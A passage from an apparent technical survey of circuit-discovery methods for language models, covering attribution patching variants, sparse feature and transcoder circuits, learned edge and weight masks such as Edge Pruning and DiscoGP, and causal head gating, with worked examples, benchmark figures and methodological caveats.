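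In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used ten points in this way. They found that plain attribution was mostly accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where averaging helped considerably. The compute required grows with the number of points and the depth of the network, because a single run can't interpolate two components when one feeds the other. EAP-IG applies the averaging to edges. It moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other instead of moving each component separately, so it needs about N forward and backward passes whatever the depth. EAP-IG circuits can still change noticeably from one sample of prompts to another.

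### RelP: replacing the gradient

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three passes of attribution patching but changes what the backward pass computes. It borrows from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining predictions. That technique starts from the measure at the output and works backward through the network, dividing each unit's score among its inputs according to their contributions. Its rules are meant to keep the total constant from layer to layer. In a transformer, applying the technique mostly means treating some factors as constants during the backward pass.

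| Part of the model | Ordinary gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Includes the change in scale | Holds the scale fixed |
| Activation function, x·Φ(x) | Uses the slope at x | Holds Φ(x) fixed |
| Attention | Includes changes in the attention weights | Holds the weights fixed |
| Product of two signals | Counts the effect through both | Counts half of that |

The activation function shows why this can help. GELU, a common choice, multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Its curve has a flat bottom near x = −0.75. If patching moves x from −0.75 to 1, the output rises by 1.01. The slope at the starting point is almost zero, so the gradient estimate is 0.001. RelP uses Φ(−0.75) = 0.227 as the slope and estimates 0.40. That is still less than half the true effect, but a search would no longer discard the neuron.

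Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of "Alice and John" prompts in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Such correlations can depend heavily on a few large values, however, and attribution patching was already known to fail badly on GPT-2 small's first MLP. On subject–verb agreement in the 70-million-parameter Pythia, circuits found with RelP were about as faithful as those found with ten-step integrated gradients and took much less computation to find.

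The gains on attention outputs were smaller. RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so a component that matters only because it changes where a later head attends gets no score for that effect. AtP\* instead recomputes those weights exactly. RelP also needs rules suited to each architecture, and its tests used prompt pairs and single-token answers.

### Running without contrast pairs

The value that replaces n_clean in attribution doesn't have to come from a second prompt. With a zero baseline, the estimate is −n_clean multiplied by the gradient, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. In 2019, Michel and colleagues chose which heads to prune using a gradient-based score that was essentially the size of this estimate. With a mean baseline, the gradient is multiplied by the component's average output minus n_clean, and finding the averages takes an extra pass over some data.

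Using a zero baseline instead of a contrast pair mainly loses specificity. When a contrast pair changes only a name, a component that behaves identically on both prompts has n_patch equal to n_clean and scores exactly zero. With a zero baseline, a head that promotes names in general is scored on everything it contributes. That head is noise when studying how the model chooses between Alice and John, but it is relevant to how the model produces a name at all, and the contrast pair would have hidden it.

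The estimate's accuracy is also less certain. Zero may be far from any value the component normally takes, and the linear approximation is less accurate over a longer step. This is less of a problem for sparse features, because most are already at zero on most inputs. Kramár and colleagues replaced activations only with values from other prompts, so their favourable results don't show how well the estimate works with either baseline.

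With a mean baseline, averaging scores across prompts can hide a component's effect. If the component's gradient were the same on every prompt, its positive and negative scores would average to exactly zero, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Taking the absolute value of each prompt's score before averaging avoids this.

A mean baseline can be preferable even when contrast pairs are available. Haklay and colleagues studied gender bias with sentences such as one in which a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them". There are several reasonable ways to alter such a sentence, and each would identify different components, so they used the mean over several versions rather than pick one arbitrarily.

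### Effects at different positions

The same component operates at every token position, and its effect may differ between positions. Many searches sum these effects into one score per component or edge. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another then totals zero and ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3. Summing can also distort the ranking even when no scores cancel. An edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions totals 3 and outranks an edge that scores 2 at a single position, even though the second edge has the largest single effect.

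Haklay and colleagues measured both problems with EAP scores for the "Alice and John" task in GPT-2 small. They listed the top 1% of edges twice, once letting scores cancel across positions and once taking absolute values first. The two lists differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for lists made by the same method from different prompts. Lists based on the sum of absolute scores and on the largest score at any one position differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for the same method on different prompts.

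Their position-aware version of EAP scores each edge separately at each position, along with the edges that cross positions, which exist only within attention heads. To score a cross-position edge, it patches one query, key or value vector, recomputes the head's output exactly, and uses the gradient for the rest of the model. On the task of completing a war's end date, the resulting circuits in GPT-2 small had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary EAP circuits that were about as faithful. Some of this reduction is expected, because an ordinary circuit must include an edge at every position or at none.

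Positions are easy to treat separately when every prompt has the same template, but when prompts differ in length, position 5 can play a different role in each. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet define the spans and apply them. Claude did better when they also marked the tokens to which the studied model's answer was most sensitive. With those marks, the circuits were about as faithful as circuits from human-designed spans, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B.

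All the prompts must contain the same spans in the same order, which rules out most ordinary text. The span labels are also a form of supervision, even when a model writes them. For a search over free text, combining positions is still the practical option, and the results above suggest taking absolute values first.

### Sparse features as components

Gradients make it possible to score sparse features, which are far too numerous to ablate individually. Marks and colleagues begin by writing an activation vector x from inside the model as

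$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is how strongly it is active, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part of x that the sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Substituting the right-hand side for x leaves the model's output unchanged because the error term makes the two sides exactly equal. Each feature and each error term then becomes a component with its own gradient. The researchers score these components by integrated gradients, keep those above a threshold, and score and filter the edges between them in a similar way.

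They tested the method on subject–verb agreement, with contrast pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measured faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m(C) is the score with everything outside the circuit C set to its average, m(M) is the full model's score, and m(∅) is the score with everything set to its average. About 100 components were enough for most of the performance of the 70-million-parameter Pythia, whereas explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were about 500 and 50,000.

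These numbers have three caveats. The feature circuits include error terms, each of which is a whole vector and may carry much more information than one neuron. The evaluation also left out the first third of the network, where components mostly respond to specific words that differed between the discovery and test data. Finally, the circuits the researchers examined in detail had 86 components in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and were only 21% faithful. The researchers had chosen a high threshold to keep the number of features to annotate manageable.

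Another experiment gives better evidence that the individual features are useful. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They then ran the search with a zero baseline and no contrast pairs. In Pythia, the search returned 67 features, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Ablating those 55 raised accuracy at identifying profession from 61.9% to 88.5% on gender-balanced data, while ablating the same number of random features did nothing. The method still needed a person to read the features, but it didn't need examples that separated gender from profession.

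### Behaviours that nobody specified

Marks and colleagues also built a search that doesn't start from a chosen task.

1. Collect tokens from a large body of text that the small Pythia predicts confidently and correctly. Leave out tokens that merely complete a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text, since copying would otherwise dominate.
2. Describe each prediction by a vector taken from the model, such as its feature activations, their estimated effects on the prediction, or the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
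3. Cluster the predictions by these vectors, so that each cluster is a candidate behaviour.
4. Run the feature search on each cluster, with a zero baseline and the negative log probability of the correct token as the measure.

This produced thousands of circuits, some of which revealed separate mechanisms that the clusters did not show. One cluster contained sequences such as "Step 1", "Step 2", "Step 3", and its circuit combined features that increment numbers in general with features that recognise a particular repeated pattern. Another contained predictions of "to" before a verb, and its circuit had two separate mechanisms for recognising where "to" fits.

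The evaluation was mostly qualitative. Marks and colleagues describe some clusters that make sense and call evaluating the rest an open problem. They don't report how many of the thousands of circuits would pass a faithfulness test on new text. When the clustering uses feature effects, predictions in the same cluster can be expected to share important features, because they were grouped by those effects. The search also adds signed effects across positions, so positive and negative effects can cancel, a problem that Haklay and colleagues later measured.

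### The reconstruction error

The error term has a substantial effect. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia's residual stream captured 85 to 96% of the activation variance, depending on the layer, but still had reported loss differences of 0.24 to 0.58. Leaving all the residual-stream error terms out of a circuit severely reduced its performance, while leaving out those for attention and MLPs did less harm.

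Including the error terms solves that problem but makes worse autoencoders look better. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that a worse autoencoder leaves more information in the error, which counts as a single component. The circuit then needs fewer components to reach the same faithfulness. In the extreme case, an autoencoder that reconstructed nothing would give a faithful circuit made only of error terms, with no features to interpret. Anyone claiming to have found a small feature circuit should therefore also report its faithfulness without the error terms.

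The Gemma study tried to find circuits without error terms. Marks and colleagues had used three autoencoders per layer, which would mean 240 for a model with 80 layers. The Gemma 9B search used four in total, about ten layers apart in the residual stream. It also learned a mask to select features instead of thresholding gradient scores. In one task, the model had to predict the result of looking up a name in a Python dictionary, or an error message if the name was missing. Integrated gradients never recovered more than half of the model's performance there, while the learned mask did much better. The study reports one circuit with 95% faithfulness and fewer than 20 features. Marks and colleagues designed their method to include error terms, so this comparison does not test it as they used it.

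The dictionary circuit relied on features that detect any repeated token, whether or not the repeated name is a key. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes when the requested name was not a key. They tested this with a dictionary in which the name appeared only as a value, so looking it up should produce an error. The model assigned a probability of 7.8% to the correct error token and 66% to a number.

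With so few autoencoders, a circuit can show which information the model needs at certain depths, but not where or how the model computes it. In the "Alice and John" task, the model has to carry a name from start to end, so the circuit needs a feature for that name in every autoencoder, even if no layer in between does anything with it. This made the circuits for that task large and hard to read.

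### When the connections explain little

Finding relevant features is easier than explaining a prediction with the connections between them. An attempt at such explanations in GPT-2 small had a negative result. It used a gradient method modelled on that of Marks and colleagues to trace single predictions back from the output through the strongest features and edges. The strongest final feature clearly promoted the token the model favoured on only two of five prompts. For "Make America Great", the feature promoted capitalised transition words in general. Even in the two successful cases (a closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and "question" after Hamlet's line), most upstream features had no clear meaning.

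The evidence is weak because it comes from informal judgments on five prompts in one small model. The researchers blamed the autoencoders, each of which approximates the model at one place independently of the others. Poorly trained features or inaccurate gradient estimates could also explain the results. Still, the results suggest that a list of sensible features shouldn't count as an explanation until the edges make sense too.

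### Transcoder attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic published a different way of connecting features and used it to trace how its model Claude adds two-digit numbers. The method builds a substitute model in which transcoder features replace the MLPs. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single feature can then represent something that ordinary autoencoders would represent separately at each layer.

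For a given prompt, the experimenter fixes the attention weights and normalisation scales at the values they had in the original model. Everything between one feature's output and another feature's input is then linear, so the edge from feature s to feature t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is the activation of s and w is a constant for that prompt. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, apart from constants and error terms. Unlike attribution patching, then, this needs no tangent to approximate a curve. The drawback is that the edges are exact for the substitute model, which may compute the same output differently from the original. An experimenter has to check the graph by intervening on the features in the original model.

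Fixing the attention weights also leaves out how the model computed them. A graph for the "Alice and John" prompt can show a head carrying "Alice" to the final position, but not why the head attended to Alice instead of John, and selecting the right name is most of the task. One could extend the graph to cover attention scores. Each score is the product of a query and a key, which are both approximately sums over features, so it splits into one term for every pair of features. With 100 active features at each of two positions, a single head would have 10,000 terms for that pair of positions, and the experimenter would have to select among them again.

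## Learning which components to keep with on/off masks

Ablation sweeps and attributions can miss redundant groups such as the six neurons for "an". Mask learning instead searches over sets of components. The experimenter freezes the model's weights, multiplies each component's output by a gate, and trains only the gates to find the smallest set of open gates that preserves the behaviour.

### The objective

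For n components with gates g₁ to gₙ, the ideal mask solves

$$\min_{g \in \{0,1\}^n} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}(M_g, x)\right] + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g_i \neq 0]$$

Here M_g is the model with the gates applied, 𝓛 is the task loss, and λ is the penalty for keeping one component. If λ is 0.01 and closing a gate raises the loss by 0.004, the gate should close. The loss comes from the whole masked model, so it reflects redundancy between components. If either of two heads can do a job, closing both raises the loss, so one of them stays.

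Gradient descent cannot solve this problem directly, because it relies on small changes and each gate is either 0 or 1. Allowing values in between doesn't make the penalty on the number of open gates usable, because a gate at 0.001 counts as open just as a gate at 0.9 does. The penalty's slope is therefore zero for any gate that is even slightly open, so it never pushes a gate towards closing. Trying every mask is as impractical as computing exact Shapley values, because both involve every subset of the components.

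Penalising the sum of the gate values would give training a usable gradient. But a half-open gate would then receive half the penalty of a fully open one, so training could weaken many components without removing any.

### Hard-concrete gates

The usual remedy is the hard-concrete gate, which is random during training and has a learned probability of being open. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which each gate has one trainable number, log α. The gate's value is computed in three steps.

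1. Sample. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute s = σ(⅔ log(u/(1−u)) + log α), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch. Compute 1.2s − 0.1, which can fall anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1.
3. Clip. Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

Suppose log α is −1 and the draw is u = 0.1. Then log(0.1/0.9) is −2.197, and s = σ(−1.465 − 1) = 0.078. Stretching s gives −0.006, and clipping that gives exactly 0, so the component is off for this run. A draw of 0.6 would have set the same gate to 0.29. Without the stretch, the gate could get close to 0 but never reach it.

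The probability that a gate is not zero now has a formula with a slope. With these constants it is

$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\big(1.5\,(\log\alpha + \log 11)\big)$$

which is 0.97 when log α is 0, 0.89 at −1 and 0.29 at −3. The sum of these probabilities replaces the count in the objective. The task loss also has a usable gradient, because for any given u the gate's value changes smoothly with log α wherever clipping doesn't apply.

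The randomness helps push gates towards 0 or 1. A gate with log α near zero takes a different value on every run, which makes the model's predictions erratic, and training can reduce that noise by moving log α far above or below zero. After training, the experimenter fixes every gate at 0 or 1.

### Pruning translation heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put gates of this kind on the attention heads of English-to-Russian translation transformers. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 48 heads. On a standard translation corpus, keeping 10 of them was enough to score within 0.15 BLEU points of the full model, and on film subtitles 4 were enough to score within 0.25. When they gated all 144 heads in the model, it matched the full score of 29.6 with 75 heads left and reached 28.90 with 26. Most of the last heads removed had recognisable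 roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

These cuts are much deeper than the roughly 20% that Michel and colleagues could remove from their translation model. The two models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from retraining, because Voita and colleagues kept adjusting the weights while the gates closed. As a result, some functions moved between heads, and heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. The result therefore shows that a translation model can learn to work with 10 heads, but not that the original model relied on those 10. Freezing the weights while training the gates avoids this problem.

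### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues gate the edges between components, and they call the method Edge Pruning. Each component also has a gate of its own, and an edge survives only if its own gate and its source's gate are both open. With edge gates alone, training tended to stall with too many edges left. A closed edge carries the value from a matched, corrupted prompt, as in ACDC, so a gate blends two values. The input to component v is

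$$\sum_{u} \left[z_{uv}\, y_u + (1 - z_{uv})\, \tilde{y}_u\right]$$

where y_u is the output of an earlier component u on the original prompt and ỹ_u is its output on the corrupted one. Every component now reads a different blend, so a single running residual stream no longer works. The program has to store all the earlier outputs and add them up again for each reader, which takes a lot of memory.

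Training minimizes the KL divergence between the masked model's output distribution and the full model's. Bhaskar and colleagues set a target share of edges to remove instead of a fixed λ. They raise this target gradually from zero and let the penalty adjust during training. They compared methods on GPT-2 small using a 30-template version of the "Alice and John" task, with each method removing 96.6% of edges.

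| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | Too slow to run | |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Choosing between the two names at random would give about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than chance here. Its running time hardly grows because training stays at 3,000 steps of 32 prompts each. On two simpler tasks, the other methods came close to Edge Pruning unless the circuit had to be very small. It also recovered the exact circuits of two tiny transformers compiled from known programs.

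The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, a Meta code model with 3.87 million edges, on expressions such as "(not False) and True". Bhaskar and colleagues fitted one mask on prompts with an instruction and another on prompts with three worked examples.

| Edges kept | Number | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
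| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The overlap is about 1,700 times what chance would produce, which is good evidence that the model uses some of the same parts for both kinds of prompt. However, the circuits match the model less closely than their accuracies suggest. On its own kind of prompt, each circuit gave the same answer as the full model only 90% or 91% of the time. Some of the differing answers corrected the model's errors, so the disagreements hardly changed the average accuracy.

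Each of these runs took 32 H100 GPUs for around 35 hours, or 1,120 GPU-hours, compared with about 45 minutes on one GPU for GPT-2 small. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* reduces the computation by using attribution patching to discard most edges before learning masks for the rest. It reports taking 46% less time with no loss of faithfulness. But if attribution patching wrongly scores an edge near zero, that edge never gets a mask, so the second stage cannot recover it.

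### DiscoGP

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, object to replacing closed edges with values from a matched prompt. On the "Alice and John" task, an edge's values on the original and matched prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means the same direction), so they argue that a "removed" edge still delivers much of its information. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompts differ by only one name and the small remaining difference may hold everything the task needs. Their method, DiscoGP, sets closed gates to zero, so it needs no matched prompts, but it may have to keep components that only supply a constant that later layers rely on.

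DiscoGP gates individual weights as well as edges. Its gates use a different trick, the straight-through estimator. The forward pass rounds each random score to 0 or 1, and the backward pass ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the unrounded score. The objective has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_x \log p_m(\hat{y} \mid x) + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

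The first part trains the masked model to give ŷ, the full model's own top answer. The second reverses the mask, so that only the discarded components run, and trains their output towards equal probabilities for all the candidate answers. The third penalises open gates.

On the "Alice and John" task in GPT-2 small, 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the edges were enough for 100% accuracy, while the discarded parts scored 49.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. On grammatical agreement, the circuit scored 98.0% and the discarded parts 26.0%. The discarded parts therefore still favoured the wrong answer, although the second part of the objective is meant to leave them with no preference. ACDC's circuit for the "Alice and John" task scored only 51.6% in the same comparison, but this test replaced the removed parts with zeros, whereas ACDC had selected the circuit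 using corrupted values in their place.

Yu and colleagues used only GPT-2 small and do not report running time or hardware. Each of the model's roughly 85 million weights outside its embeddings has its own gate, so the number of gates grows with the model, and every training step has to run both the circuit and its complement. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* instead gates units of several sizes, from whole blocks down to single neurons, with a separate penalty for each size.

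### Which targets need labels

| Training target | Used by | Correct answers needed? | What else the experimenter supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | Voita and colleagues | Yes | Nothing |
| Full model's output distribution | Edge Pruning | No | Contrast pairs |
| Full model's top answer | DiscoGP | No | A list of candidate answers |

Edge Pruning needs contrast pairs because of the values it substitutes for the edges it removes. With zeros or means as the substitutes, one could train the masks to match the full model's output distribution using only prompts.

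Training a mask to match reference answers favors turning off components that cause mistakes, so the masked model can outperform the original. That is useful for compressing a model, but when the goal is to explain the model, its own original output is usually the better target, as it is in ablation.

Matching the whole distribution is also a stricter target than matching the top answer. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran Edge Pruning several times with each target on the names task. When the target was the whole distribution, the masks averaged 499 edges, and the lowest overlap between any two was 34%, measured as the edges in both masks divided by the edges in either. When only the task answer counted, the average fell to 320 edges and the lowest overlap to 6.4%, with similar accuracy. Fewer masks satisfy the stricter target, but some of the extra edges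 probably affect parts of the output unrelated to choosing a name.

### Half-open gates and the penalty

Gates can end training at values between 0 and 1, and the masked model may depend on those values. Suppose ten similar components can each add 1 to a logit and the task needs a total of 3. Setting all ten gates to 0.3 gives that total. Rounding with a threshold of 0.5 closes every gate and gives a total of 0, while a threshold of 0.2 opens every gate and gives 10.

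A histogram of the gates will show a cluster in the middle, and the loss on held-out prompts will jump when the gates become binary. Only the loss after rounding measures how well the circuit performs. Bhaskar and colleagues choose the cut-off so that the share of open gates equals the average gate value before rounding. In the example, that would open the three largest gates. Their cut-offs usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8, which suggests that some gates had not fully settled at 0 or 1. DiscoGP avoids this final jump because its masks are binary throughout, but it computes its gradient from a smoother function than the one the model ran, which introduces error during training instead.

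The penalty can also cause problems. If it is too weak, nearly every gate stays open, and if it is too strong or rises too fast, gates can close before the other components have adjusted. Bhaskar and colleagues ran into both problems on a three-layer compiled transformer that reverses lists, and solved them by training for 6,000 steps and raising the sparsity target slowly. Their runs also tended to stop short of the target, so they often set it above 100%. Fitting masks at several penalties and plotting faithfulness against the number of open gates reveals these problems, which a single mask does not. An unstable fit shows up as sudden jumps or as larger circuits that perform worse than smaller ones.

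### Different starts, different masks

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that the objective is non-convex. Training can therefore stop at different solutions depending on where it starts and on the random draws along the way. Some of these solutions are equally good. For example, if either of two heads can do a job, the penalty is λ whichever one is kept.

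Bhaskar and colleagues fitted masks from 12 random starts on each of three tasks. Size and faithfulness hardly varied, but two masks for the same task typically had an overlap of 0.5 to 0.7. DiscoGP varies more, and Chen and colleagues found an overlap of 18.5% between two of its masks for the names task. They then added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier mask and obtained two circuits that both scored 100%. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, where two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Similar accuracy across runs is therefore no evidence that the runs found the same components, and overlap has to be measured separately.

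### Behaviour that the mask creates

Fitting a mask is a kind of training. A mask with 48 gates has little room to create a new solution, but one with 85 million may be able to combine the model's parts in a way the full model never does. Testing on held-out prompts shows whether a mask has memorised its training data, but not whether a solution that generalises is one the full model uses.

Chen and colleagues report a circuit that may solve its task differently from the intact model. Three edges in GPT-2 small form a path from the input through the first MLP to one late attention head and on to the output. With every other edge set to zero, this path picks the right name 86.7% of the time. The mask has removed everything that determines where the head attends, so the head should spread its attention evenly over the prompt and read the repeated name twice. If it lowers the scores of the names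 it reads, as some heads in this model do, it would lower the repeated name's score more, leaving the right name with the higher score. The circuit would then be counting names, which an intact head that attends selectively would not do. Even if this account is wrong, the 86.7% accuracy alone can't show whether the circuit works the way the intact model does.

A control for this problem is to fit the same kind of mask to a model that cannot do the task:

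1. Copy the model and shuffle the weights within each matrix, which keeps their sizes and destroys what they learned.
2. Fit a mask to the copy with the same gates, prompts, penalty and number of training steps.
3. Compare the two masks on held-out prompts at the same number of open gates.

The training target must also stay the same. If the original mask was trained to match the full model's output, the mask on the shuffled copy should be trained to match that same output, not the copy's. Otherwise the control only tests whether a random network can reproduce its own output when masked.

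Suppose guessing gives 50% and the real mask scores 98%. If the control scores 52%, the result depends on something the model learned. If it scores 90%, the gates account for most of the improvement over guessing, and the experimenter should use fewer or coarser gates. Even when the control score is low, the mask may have put learned parts to a new use, as in the three-edge example. A further check is to test the circuit's edges in the intact model. Bhaskar and colleagues removed each edge of four circuits twice, once from the circuit and once from the full model. Edges that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, and the effects of removing them were nearly linearly related. Removing some edges did a little damage in the circuit and none in the model, possibly because the circuit had lost its backups. The researchers still warn that a circuit can match the model's output perfectly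 and misrepresent how the model computes it.

### What a closed gate means

Even when a mask is stable and passes these checks, it is still unclear why a given gate is closed. The component may do nothing for the task, it may make the loss worse, or a component that the mask keeps may be able to do the same job. Further ablations can sometimes distinguish these cases.

| Why the gate closed | Removing the component alone from the full model | Removing it along with its possible substitutes |
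|---|---|---|
| Useless | No change | Same damage as removing only the substitutes |
| Harmful | Loss falls | Less damage than removing only the substitutes |
| Replaceable | Little or no change | More damage than removing only the substitutes |

Filling in the last column requires knowing which components might substitute for one another, which a single mask doesn't show. Which components count as "harmful" also depends on whether the target is the correct answer or the model's own output. Causal head gating tries to separate these cases by fitting every gate twice, once with an objective that favors open gates and once with one that favors closed gates.

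## Causal head gating: fitting each attention head's gate under opposite pressures

Causal head gating, which Nam and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, fits the gates on a model's attention heads twice, once with a reward for open gates and once with a reward for closed ones, then compares the results head by head. If a head matters, its gate should end up in the same state both times; otherwise, the gate should open or close according to the reward.

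### The gate and the loss

Each attention head has one gate. It multiplies the head's output after the head has taken its weighted mix of earlier positions, and before the layer's output matrix combines the heads:

$$Z_{\ell,h} = G_{\ell,h}\cdot\left(A_{\ell,h}V_{\ell,h}\right)$$

Here G is the gate of head h in layer ℓ, A holds the attention weights and V holds the head's value vectors. The same gate applies at every position and on every prompt. The model's own weights stay frozen, so the method fits only 1,024 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B.

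The gates minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;\,G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

where x is a prompt and y is the text that should follow it, which may be one word or a whole worked solution. The first part is the next-token loss. In the second part, σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the sigmoid function. It turns a gate back into an unbounded number z = log(G/(1−G)), which is 0 for a half-open gate, 2.2 for a gate at 0.9 and −2.2 for a gate at 0.1. A positive λ rewards high values of z and so opens gates, while a negative λ closes them.

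Using z instead of the gate itself keeps the push on z constant. A penalty on the gate would push z less and less as the gate approached 0 or 1, because the sigmoid flattens out there. But z has no upper or lower limit, so the second part of the loss could eventually outweigh the first. Nam and colleagues prevent this by clipping z, which stops the push once z passes a set limit. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), which later applied the method, uses limits of −4 and 4, corresponding to gates of 0.018 and 0.982.

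The size of λ determines how much a head has to matter before the method counts it as relevant. Ren and colleagues average the second part of the objective over all heads and use a λ of 0.1 in either direction. In a model with 1,024 heads, moving one gate from one limit to the other then changes the objective by 8 × 0.1/1,024, or about 0.0008. The fit that rewards closing will therefore close roughly any head whose removal raises the loss by less than 0.0008 per token. A head is "irrelevant" only for a particular λ, and more heads would count as irrelevant with a larger one.

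The fitting has three steps:

1. Fit the gates with λ at zero, so that only the next-token loss moves them.
2. Copy the result and continue with a positive λ. The final gates are called G⁺.
3. Return to the result of step 1 and continue with a negative λ. The final gates are called G⁻.

Both later fits start from the same gates because fits from different starts can settle on different heads for reasons unrelated to λ. The example in PyPI's *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, the listing for a Python package that runs the method, fits ten masks at once, with 500 updates without the penalty and then 500 with it. The package lets users choose which tokens count towards the loss, such as only the final answer or the whole target text.

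### Three scores for each head

A facilitating head supports the task, so its gate should stay open even when the fit rewards closing it, and its facilitation score is G⁻. An interfering head harms the task, so its gate should stay closed even when the fit rewards opening it, and its interference score is 1 − G⁺. An irrelevant head's gate opens or closes with the reward in both fits, and its irrelevance score is G⁺ × (1 − G⁻).

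| | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Head 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.96** | 0.04 |
| Head 3 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | **0.92** |

In the paper's body text, the formula for irrelevance is G⁻ × (1 − G⁺), which would give Head 3 a score of 0.0015. This report instead uses the formula in the paper's table of roles, and that formula matches the definition.

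The misprinted expression, G⁻(1 − G⁺), is useful as a check because it is the amount by which the sum of the three scores exceeds 1. It is large only when a gate closes in the fit that rewards opening and stays open in the fit that rewards closing. This can happen when the two fits settle on different combinations of heads, so that a head is harmful in one and needed in the other. Nam and colleagues mention rare cases in which the two fits diverge, presumably in this way, and suggest that interactions between heads may explain them.

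The method identifies harmful heads but does not distinguish useless heads from replaceable ones. If either of two heads can do a job, G⁺ leaves both open and G⁻ can close one. The closed head then counts as irrelevant and the other as facilitating, although both do the same thing. Repeating the fit from other random starts helps, since a replaceable head should count as facilitating in some runs and a useless head in none.

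The penalty doesn't always favour one head over the other. Suppose the two heads' contributions simply add, and the task needs the equivalent of one fully open head. Gates of 0.98 and 0.02 have z values of 3.89 and −3.89, while two gates of 0.5 both have z values of zero. Both pairs sum to zero, so the penalty is the same. Both heads could therefore finish half-open with a facilitation score of 0.5, and a cut-off at 0.5 would then count both, one or neither depending on small errors.

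### The roles in four Llama models

Nam and colleagues fitted gates to four models from Meta's Llama 3 family on three datasets. One model had 1 billion parameters, two had 3 billion, and one had 8 billion. One of the 3-billion-parameter models had extra training to follow instructions. The datasets contained mathematical problems with solutions, questions about syntax, and multiple-choice questions about common sense. They used ten random seeds for each model and dataset, which produced 120 pairs of G⁺ and G⁻.

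To check the scores, they started from G⁺ and ranked the heads by one score at a time. They then worked down each ranking, comparing the log-probability of the target text with those heads' gates at 0 and at 1. Removing facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, removing irrelevant heads barely changed it, and removing interfering heads raised it until no such heads were left.

This check shows that the fitted gates predict the effect of full removal, which isn't guaranteed when gates can be partly open. But it starts from G⁺, where the fit had already adjusted the gates to suit the task. Removing a single facilitating head from the intact model might still have no effect, because another head could take over.

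The table below gives the share of heads that scored at least 0.5.

| Dataset | Facilitating | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% |

Nam and colleagues suggest that mathematics involves more heads because it is more complex and requires several steps. The words and formatting in worked solutions may also bring in heads unrelated to mathematics. Target length may also change the balance between loss and penalty, because the loss as printed is summed over the target's tokens. If closing a head raises the loss by 0.001 per token, it raises the total by 0.2 for a 200-token solution and by 0.001 for a one-token answer, so the same λ could leave the head open for the solution and close it for the answer. Averaging the loss over tokens, as Ren and colleagues do, would avoid this length effect. A comparison between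 tasks should at least use targets of similar length.

### What the correlations between models compare

Nam and colleagues also report close agreement between the models. They correlated each of the three head scores between every pair of models on each dataset. The lowest of these 54 correlations was 0.949 and the average was 0.992.

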